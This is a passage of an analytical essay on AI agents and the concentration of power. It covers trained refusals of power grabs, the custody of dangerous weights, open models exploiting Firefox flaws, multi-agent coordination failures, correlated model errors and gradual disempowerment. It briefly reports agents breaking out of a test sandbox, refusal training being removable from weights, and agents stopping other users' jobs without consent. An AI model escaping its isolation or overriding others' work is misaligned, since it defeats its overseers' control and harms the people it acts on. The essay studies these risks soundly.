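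A much smaller case shows why copying matters. Suppose a minister quietly orders forty caseworkers to reject every claim from a district that voted for the opposition, and each caseworker independently has a 10% chance of disobeying. The chance that all forty comply is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If forty copies of one agent do the work instead, and there is a 10% chance that its developer trained it to refuse such orders, the chance that all forty comply is about 90%.

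Real caseworkers don't act independently. They watch what their colleagues do, and they may lose their jobs if they object. A single refusal may achieve nothing unless the person who refuses tells a newspaper. But the minister can't know in advance who will object, and this uncertainty probably stops the minister from giving some orders.

People can obstruct an illegitimate power grab by refusing to take part, and Anthropic has tried to train its Claude models to do the same. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 says that such power grabs "have historically needed many human hands to help". It asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, it says Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can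 still hold the winner to account, and whether the person seeking power acts openly. The constitution forbids a few things regardless of the argument for them, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

If the training works, it could provide a stronger check than the caseworkers did. All forty copies would refuse the minister, none would fear losing a pension, and he could find this out only by asking. But the check would be imperfect, because the minister could divide an order to target one district into small tasks that are harder to recognize. Setting a stricter deadline or requiring an extra document, for example, doesn't look like an attack on the opposition.

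Even if AI agents refused every order they should, a minister who once needed the consent of forty caseworkers would instead need the consent of the agents' developer, or of another developer that asks fewer questions. No single person could rewrite the KGB officers' consciences, which came from their separate lives, but a single company, Anthropic, can edit the constitution that Claude's refusals depend on. That constitution covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company also has specialized models that don't fully fit it.

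### The Pentagon's objection

The United States government has already objected to this kind of dependence. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

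The ruling may not be final. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the designation still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon and Davidson's group both observe that whoever trains a model keeps some power over everyone who uses it. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because voters choose the government and not Anthropic, and an army has a serious problem if its equipment might stop working when a supplier disapproves. But if the government can insist on agents with no refusals of their own, it gains an army that won't refuse orders, which no Soviet hardliner had.

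A refusal that one company builds into its AI protects people only as long as customers can't buy the same capability without it. Safe boilers were in the same position before 1852. Congress could require the same refusals of every supplier, publish them, and let courts decide disputed cases. The limits on military AI would then come from a law instead of a company's character document. But Congress is one of the institutions that a coup would try to push aside, so it might be wise to have both the law and the company's document.

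So agents don't make it practically necessary for a few people to hold this power, but replacing officials with copies of one model makes that much more likely. An agency could divide the work among models from several developers, as Davidson and his colleagues suggest for the military, or keep human officials for orders that could be abused. Either choice would cost more and be less convenient.

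### Guarding dangerous models

Another weakness of trained refusals, as Ball and Hackemann note, is that later training can remove them, and anyone with a model's weights can do this training. A developer who wants the refusals to last therefore has to keep the weights secret and have someone guard them.

Winner thought that the atom bomb needed a rigid chain of command, and Ayres expected plutonium to bring vetting and surveillance. AI companies began to adopt slightly similar controls in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found that the model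 was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Customers could use it over the internet without holding the weights. Unlike plutonium, a dangerous model can be shared this way, so guarding it doesn't require denying everyone its use.

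Weights differ from plutonium in other ways too. Ergo's 1,100 gigabytes would fit on a portable drive, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. More importantly, competitors don't need to steal a model to catch up with it. In the eighty years since the first nuclear test, only nine countries have acquired and kept nuclear weapons, but open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

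Epoch AI tested this in practice with GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Software developers often publish the fix for a security flaw before it reaches users. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then attack people who don't have the new version yet. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, working alone on an isolated computer, successfully used this method against six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It could not do the same to Chrome.

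Guarding a model gives people time to prepare, but probably not much more. While only one company has a model that could do severe damage, strict custody seems practically necessary, for the same reason as with plutonium. Once others publish comparable models, guarding the original achieves little.

Custody of a powerful agent also gives its holder more power than containing the danger requires. Anthropic chose which organizations got the first chance to repair their software. Someone had to choose, because giving everyone access would have included attackers, but a public body could have chosen the organizations or set rules for choosing them.

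In early December, the dispute spread to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

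This pattern worried Ayres. Once the discovery exists, almost any responsible person would want to keep it from criminals for a while, and the agency that offers to help will also decide who may work on it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A weak cipher, unlike plutonium, is replaceable, although banks, phone makers and governments may take years to replace it. Secrecy is necessary until they finish, which is a good reason to ask for an end date.

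### Removing the danger, or preparing for it

To make Kimi K3.1 Pro safe enough to give away, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still kept about five-sixths of the improvement (48 of 57.5 points).

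Filtering hacking material out of a model's training data resembles the proposal to spike plutonium, but the filtering removed little of the danger. Much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, which customers want the model to know. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Filtering might work better for dangerous knowledge that overlaps less with everyday work, such as how to make a particular virus more contagious.

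The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put less effort into keeping models from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation is very hard to enforce and makes society brittle, because protection depends on a few guarded places and a single leak can undo it. They also argue that it reduces competition, since only large companies can meet strict licensing conditions. They prefer *resilience*, which means strengthening the likely targets of attack. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws and repair them first.

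The Firefox experiment supports both sides of this argument. GLM 5.3 was already public, so restricting Claude could not have prevented its use, and browser makers could protect people by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them. But Epoch AI points out that phones and the built-in software of internet routers have the same delay between publishing and delivering fixes, and many people never update their routers. Resilience takes time, and custody of the most advanced models is one way to gain that time. Resilience also works less well where defense is inherently slow, as with a new disease, because factories must make vaccines and clinics must administer them.

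How long access to the models must stay restricted therefore depends partly on how quickly everyone else repairs their defenses. A government that pays for faster repairs can safely let more people have the models.

### The standards agents connect through

Even if the benefits office runs its own open-weight model on its own computers, with guidance that claimants helped to write, its agent still has to connect to payroll databases, banks and the post office, and somebody has decided how those connections work.

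Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, studied four older technologies that also acted on people's behalf: ad blockers, recommender systems that choose what people see online, robo-advisors that invest their savings, and spam filters. They asked who ended up deciding what these tools could do for users, and whether anyone could challenge the decision.

| Technology | Who could challenge the rules at first | Who decides now | Result for users |
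|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Anyone could read, copy and correct the volunteers' lists of ads to block | Largely Google, through its Chrome browser and an industry coalition | Full blocking on Firefox, weaker blocking on Chrome |
| Recommender systems | Nobody outside the platforms | The platforms, with some new European rules | Personalized feeds whose goals users can't inspect |
| Robo-advisors | The public, through regulators' open procedures | Regulators set duties, but companies choose questionnaires and defaults | Cheap investing, though one risk label can mean very different portfolios |
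| Spam filters | Any operator of a mail server could take part in public blocklists | A few large email providers and a closed industry forum | Much less spam, but blocked senders seldom learn why |

Spam filters illustrate how a service can get better for each user while users as a group lose the ability to influence it. In the 1990s, volunteers published lists of computers that sent spam, and people argued in public about who belonged on them. After criminals began sending spam from huge networks of hijacked computers, the large email providers trained filters on data that only they had. Inboxes improved a lot, but a small organization whose newsletter now goes to the spam folder has no comparable place to dispute it.

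Better filters might have required data on that scale, in which case the loss of public control was practically necessary. Gamba and colleagues say that their cases don't settle this. Ad blocking is better evidence because the alternative survived. In 2019 Google, the largest seller of the ads that people were blocking, announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system, citing security and speed. The new design limited how many filtering rules an extension could apply and no longer let it inspect each request as it happened. Firefox kept the old design, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works there in full, so Google's choice was contingent.

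Something similar may be happening with agents. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Connecting 20 kinds of agent to 1,000 services would take 20,000 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only 1,020 implementations with one, because each agent and each service has to support it only once. The difference is so large that some common standard is close to a practical necessity. Other large developers adopted the protocol within a year, and Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.

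The saving doesn't determine who runs the standard. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, and the project publishes its discussions. But a governing board decides the foundation's budget, investments and membership, and the board's members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. User organizations have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision have no procedure for contesting it. Other standards bodies have made stronger commitments to users, so this arrangement could be different too. The Internet Architecture Board says protocols should favor end users when interests conflict, and the World Wide Web Consortium's design principles rank users above the people who write web pages and browsers.

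Better alignment training can't fix this, because a model that wants to help a claimant can use only the tools and data that the protocol and the hosting company allow. Gamba and colleagues write that keeping a field open to challenge is a problem that "better training does not solve." Robo-advisors could recommend a suitable portfolio to each customer while their defaults and choice of funds favored the company across the whole platform.

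Four cases, all from the United States and Europe, can suggest a tendency but can't show how often it occurs. The protocol is also easier to escape than Chrome was, since its license lets anyone run and modify it. An office that modified it could connect its own systems however it liked. But if banks and payroll companies supported only the official version, the office's changes would work only between its own systems.

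For claimants, much depends on technical details, such as whether agents keep records of their actions in a form that outsiders can read. Usually, only the company hosting an agent can read them now. The outside body that looks for hidden patterns in an office's refusals would need those records, and requiring them in the standard would be far easier than negotiating for them with every vendor. The volunteers who ran the ad-blocking lists had five years before an industry program began to replace their rules, and the public spam blocklists had eight. By comparison, the agent protocol had an industry board after thirteen months, and the technical standards under the European Union's AI Act that might affect it are not due until 2027.

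## Effects that arise among many agents

Common standards let many agents reach the same booking page or fund at once, and the result can be bad even if each agent does its job well. Suppose the benefits office offers 60 interview slots a week and 50 claimants need one. Each claimant has an AI agent that can book a second slot in case her child falls ill or her bus breaks down. One agent can do this without hurting anyone, but if all 50 try, the 30 fastest take all 60 slots and 20 claimants get no interview.

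None of these agents lied, broke a rule or let down its user. Training them to be more faithful to their users would only make backup slots more common. A developer could train its agents to take one slot each, but then claimants with another company's agents would get the backup slots. The office could fix the problem much more easily by programming the booking page to allow only one slot per claimant.

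The shortage is a property of the group rather than of any single agent. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this kind of effect in an experiment with 24 groups of nine agents. Each agent could send a request to resource A or resource B, or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. The researchers put a random number in each agent's prompt. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. The full set of prompts was identical in both conditions, so only the grouping changed. Mixing the numbers barely affected the total number of requests to A (158 instead of 160, out of 216), but it let nine of the 24 groups finish every job, which nobody could have predicted by inspecting the agents one at a time.

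### When safety is nobody's task

Agents can also fail as a group when they all work for the same employer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, an agent serving as project manager split each job into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The coders could not message one another.

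One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a perfect program had to treat 27 people, at an average cost of

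(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and saving money, and teams favored saving money more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the others. So an operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

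Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the difference to about 4 points. This kind of analysis can't exclude a hidden common cause, and the link was much weaker for the news job.

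Developers train agents to finish the assigned task and leave everything else alone, and the coders were mostly doing that. An agent that rewrites its colleagues' work whenever it disagrees can also be dangerous, so it is hard to train this problem out of single agents without causing the opposite one.

Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, and also wrote a document of safety requirements for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. It nearly did the same for the news job, except with one model, which stayed 8 points behind. The document alone didn't make the coders test more, but it seems to have made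 their choices more cautious.

All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents might respond differently. Still, a benefits office could easily copy the remedy. If one agent checks incomes, another summarizes letters and a third records decisions, the office can make one of them, or preferably a caseworker, responsible for what happens to the claimant and able to stop a refusal.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

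A team with one employer has a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied teams of agents that each served a different person while drawing on the same limited resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests, in 77 scenarios using up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5. For the computing budget and the code queue, the figures are shares of the best possible value. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient moved to make room got a new one.

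| Shared resource | One agent per user | One coordinator | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 30% | 64% | An extra agent that ranked jobs by value; teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | A priority order that every agent knew, and a lead who dropped the last item (97%) |
| A fully booked clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers said (95.3%) |

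In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one member made a special request. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did. Agents often checked out before they had read the message with the request. The researchers reran failed attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

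More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message each other and relied on shared patient notes. Larger groups were also a problem, as the share of Claude Sonnet 5's agents that took any action fell from 66% when four users shared the computing budget to 10% when sixteen did.

Training influenced how agents treated each other. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. However, sessions with such interference usually produced more total value than sessions without it.

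These results show a tradeoff between good group outcomes and decentralization. The coordinator did well partly because it saw every request and could put the most valuable ones first. The researchers had given each job a value, so there was a correct answer about which outcome was best. If fifty families want ten apartments, no such answer exists. Whoever runs the coordinator then decides whose need counts most, which is a form of centralized control, whereas a family with its own agent would at least have an agent arguing for it.

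The remedies suggest a compromise in which users keep their own agents and a common rule settles who goes first. In the code queue, Opus 5's agents did about as well without a lead as with one once they knew the priority order. Somebody still has to write that order, as somebody had to set the hours in Engels's cotton mill, but an elected council or the users themselves could do it. The experiments are good evidence that agents sharing a scarce resource need a binding rule, but much weaker evidence that they need a single agent in charge.

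*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents through such rules. It cites simulated markets in which agents divided products among themselves, or competed less, although nobody had told them to. Each agent pursued its own seller's profit, as intended, and customers were worse off. The paper's "governance graph" specifies which agents may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review the evidence. As a penalty, for example, the benefits office could cancel both slots if an agent books two.

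Pierucci and colleagues also argue for rules because capable models may develop goals of their own, but the booking example shows that the case for rules doesn't depend on this. A penalty has to matter to somebody, so it should probably fall on the agent's user or supplier. Enforcing it also requires an authority over all the agents involved. The owner of a booking page has that authority, but agents from many companies can meet where nobody does.

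### The same mistake everywhere

Agents that never interact can still fail together. Suppose a second AI model reviews every refusal, and each model is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the reviewer is a copy of the original and gets the same file, it will repeat nearly every mistake. In general,

both wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the error rate of each model and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur in the same cases.

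*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports this correlation for models judging which of two answers was better. Applied to the 10% error rate, its figures give:

| The two models | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (hypothetical) | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading proprietary model and an open-weight one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Exact copies (hypothetical) | 1 | 10% |

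Two of Google's Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40, so choosing the second model from a different company had no benefit. A weaker but less similar reviewer might be more useful. Even if the open-weight model were wrong twice as often, both models would be wrong in only 2.8% of cases, though the reviewer would also object to more correct decisions.

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all fifteen leading models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those questions. This happened more often than would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

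In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the 20% were presumably rejected because they were a poor fit for the job, not because the models made the same error.

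In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) help to separate the effects of alignment design from those that come with adoption. They had ten fairly small open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of invented job applicants, before and after *post-training*, the stage that includes alignment training. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models came to agree more about qualifications. But eight of the ten also shifted against older applicants. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

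Training that makes each model a better recruiter can also make it more common for an applicant to be rejected by all of them. An employer who tests only one model can't see this. Bone and colleagues want regulators to compare biases across firms, and suggest that firms build their own alignment data instead of using the same public datasets. This change to training is meant to make models differ from one another, which nobody can achieve by improving a single model.

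Real hiring data show a smaller effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines employers that screened applicants with pymetrics' software, which is not an AI agent. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all ten, and rejections coincided more often than they would have if the decisions had been independent.

Caseworkers share prejudices too, but probably to a lesser degree. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), when three older language models forecast events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

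*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes a good point against some of this worry: if the number of jobs is fixed, employers sharing an algorithm can change who goes without a job but not how many people do. The same is true when fifty families compete for ten apartments. It isn't true of housing support, which every eligible family should receive. If every office makes the same mistake there, more families go without help, and sending appeals to a person or a dissimilar model reduces that number.

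### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It begins with the claim that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this.

People keep these systems working in their interest partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for people matters even more. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. A city council that needs bus drivers has a reason to help them with the rent, even if it doesn't care about them.

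Their main evidence is the *rentier state*, a government that lives on income such as oil revenue. It depends less on its citizens, and they tend to have less influence over it. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another, since they do little paid work but many democracies treat them rather well. This is presumably because they vote and everyone else expects to grow old. So being needed is probably an important protection, but not the only one.

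The next premise is that AI will weaken both kinds of influence. Workers can't strike effectively if nobody needs their labor, families without wages have less to spend, and automated police don't sympathize with a crowd. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move to others, but AI might eventually do nearly all of them. The argument depends heavily on this, and it has not happened yet. The argument applies even to obedient AI, because an agent that faithfully does a bus driver's job still removes the city's need for the driver.

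Kulveit and colleagues add that AI will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, for instance by making media more addictive. Problems in one system can also spread to the others, as when companies enriched by AI lobby the government. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people become more dependent on a state that no longer relies on their earnings. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, concludes that governments should pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

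Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose, permanently, the ability to influence their institutions, and perhaps even to feed themselves. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could start before AI replaces anyone, because people working with AI might outcompete people working alone, even if their work reflects human values less well.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or leave a few people in power. If machines do all the work, the income goes to whoever owns them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and could probably agree to stop before they lost control. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely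 as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One answer is that owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in how the government spends the money. An agent that serves a ministry faithfully might likewise serve the institution against the minister's interests. But the example also supports Davidson, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were impossible to miss.

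Davidson is probably right that some people would keep power. But for most people, this dispute is about who would rule them, because a benefits claimant who owns no shares and runs no ministry would lose her influence whether or not others kept theirs. Davidson accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they don't need.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance, conflict and changes of mind. This criticism is fair, since people rarely give up their livelihoods quietly. But strikes and tax revolts work because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI reduces that need, resistance may weaken while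 the reasons for it grow.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

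Workers necessarily lose bargaining power when agents replace them, just as pickers lost work when farms adopted the tomato harvester. They don't have to lose the vote, the right to appeal or a share of the income as well. A country can protect these by law even if it no longer needs most people's work, as democracies already do for pensioners, but voters will find such laws easier to win while their work still gives them bargaining power.

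## When the decision to adopt matters more than the design

A city that gives its bus routes to AI agents stops needing drivers, however well the agents drive. If it wants drivers to keep their bargaining power, it has to limit how much work it hands over. With most other properties of agents, people can choose between improving the agents and using them less. Winner thought the initial choice whether to adopt was decisive for intractable technologies, but usually only some of an agent's properties are fixed.

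Limiting adoption does more than redesign if every design that can do the job has the harmful property, if the harm outweighs the benefits people would lose, and if someone can still limit adoption. Plutonium recycling met all three conditions in 1975, assuming Ayres was right that it would require policing that erodes civil liberties. The atomic bomb does not meet the third condition for a country whose enemies already have it. Low overpasses do not meet the first, because New York could have built them higher.

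### Fourteen units of harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent handling every claim in the benefits office would do 14 units of harm a year beyond what caseworkers would have done. Six units come from fixed properties, such as decisions that nobody reviews. The other eight depend on design, and include misread payslips and confusing letters. Better design could cut the eight units to two. The office could also limit the agent to 40% of claims, which would forgo 60% of the benefit. If harm is proportional to the number of claims the agent handles, then

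harm = share of claims × (fixed harm + design-dependent harm)

| | Harm | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, all claims | 6 + 8 = 14 | 100% |
| Better design, all claims | 6 + 2 = 8 | 100% |
| Original agent, 40% of claims | 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 | 40% |
| Better design, 40% of claims | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 | 40% |

The limit removes 8.4 units of harm, compared with 6 for better design. But it also gives up much more of the benefit than better design, which gives up none.

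The answer changes when the fixed share is small. If only one of the 14 units were fixed, and better design again removed three-quarters of the rest, 1 + 13/4 = 4.25 units would remain. That is less than the 5.6 left by the limit, and the office would keep the whole benefit. In general, if a share *f* of the harm is fixed, better design leaves *f* + (1 − *f*)/4 of it, while the limit leaves 0.4. With these figures, design removes more harm than the limit only when *f* is below 0.2. In the original example *f* is 0.43, so the limit removes more.

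When all claims are alike, the office does best by using the agent for all of them or for none, so a partial limit such as 40% is never the best choice. Suppose the agent's full benefit is worth 10 units. With the better design, using it for every claim gives a net gain of 10 − 8 = 2, while using it for a random 40% gives only 4 − 3.2 = 0.8. If the full benefit were worth less than 8 units, the best choice would be not to use the agent at all.

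But claims differ, and the simplest 40% might account for just one of the eight units of harm. Using the agent only for those would give a net benefit of 4 − 1 = 3, which is better than using it for everything. So it matters a great deal which claims the office keeps for its caseworkers. A partial limit can also make sense while nobody knows how large the harm and benefit are.

Real offices can't measure harm this neatly, and someone would have to decide how many hours of saved work justify one family wrongly losing its housing support. The fixed share also depends on the budget, since paying for a caseworker to weigh every refusal would let design reduce some of the six units counted here as fixed. Before limiting the agent, the office should find out whether spending more on it would reduce harm as much.

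### Degrees of adoption

The share of claims is only one of the things an office can limit.

| | Narrow adoption | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The agent finds missing documents | The agent decides claims |
| Authority | It can grant claims, but refusals wait for a caseworker | It can grant, refuse and stop payments |
| Time | A one-year trial that ends unless the office renews it | A contract with no end date |
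| Way back | Caseworkers still decide some claims, and the office can read its own records | The caseworkers have left, and only the vendor's software can read the records |

The last two rows are easy to neglect because they make no difference on the first day. If a trial ends automatically, the people who want to keep the agent have to argue for it. Otherwise the people who want to stop using it have to argue, probably after the office has lost the staff it would need to work without it.

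Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, proposes deciding what to delegate by asking whether people can undo an action, how much it affects them, whether it expresses something essential about who they are, and whether there is time to review it. Valente would never let agents make irreversible medical decisions or binding legal commitments alone, even if their users agreed. The proposal is about assistants that act for their own users, whereas the benefits agent acts *on* claimants, who delegated nothing to it. The office should therefore answer these questions from the claimant's side. The question about time is especially useful because a refusal can usually wait two days for a caseworker to review it.

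Valente also warns that people who have to approve everything start approving without reading. Two signs of this are very quick approvals and serious actions being approved as readily as trivial ones. If caseworkers approve refusals after an average of eight seconds, the office has adopted the agent more widely than its rules suggest.

An agent can also widen its own adoption by starting another agent to help. Permission to do this lets it decide how much of the office's work agents do. In a discussion below Valente's text, a reader asked who would be responsible for the second agent. Valente replied that the first should have no authority to create it unless a person approves each case.

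### Refusing full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls, and they oppose building those at the top level. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks which path to follow, which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the constraints people have set. Below that level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code might find a way around the block.

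Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news, and sorted them under 14 values. They concluded that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and recommended agents that leave people some control.

This is a reasoned survey and doesn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause accidents. Mitchell and colleagues say agents can become more helpful and efficient as they gain autonomy, so it is unclear why the benefit should vanish when agents become fully autonomous. Supporters of full autonomy say it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or help very capable AI solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control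 over such AI too.

Another reply is that programmers now use agents every day to write and run code. If such an agent works on an isolated computer, it arguably stays within constraints that people have set. Whether it counts as fully autonomous then depends on how good the isolation is, which is a matter of system design. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote the paper.

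An agent's ability to write code is also a poor measure of its power over people. A benefits agent limited to a fixed set of tools can stop a family's rent money, even though it is one level below the top, where an agent might only be drawing charts. The office could easily rule out full autonomy, because processing claims doesn't require new code, but it would still have to decide nearly everything else about its agent.

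Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. This is a strong argument for having people check before anyone does something irreversible, but not for giving up the warning computers.

### The plutonium of AI

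Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, argues for refusing facial recognition because of how it works. He compares it to plutonium, which has a few good uses, such as powering space probes, but is so dangerous that governments control it tightly. Facial recognition turns faces into numbers and compares them, and people have long used body measurements to invent and rank racial categories. Stark therefore thinks that even a technically perfect system would push a society toward racism, and that the benefits are too small to justify this because there are other ways to check someone's identity. He would ban almost all uses, with possible exceptions such as a regulated device for people with impaired vision.

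The first part of this argument passes the test for fixed properties, because facial recognition requires measuring faces under any design. The step from measurement to racism is weaker. A phone that compares its owner's face with one stored record only has to distinguish the owner from everyone else. It may make more mistakes with darker-skinned women, as researchers have found with many commercial systems, but better design can reduce that difference.

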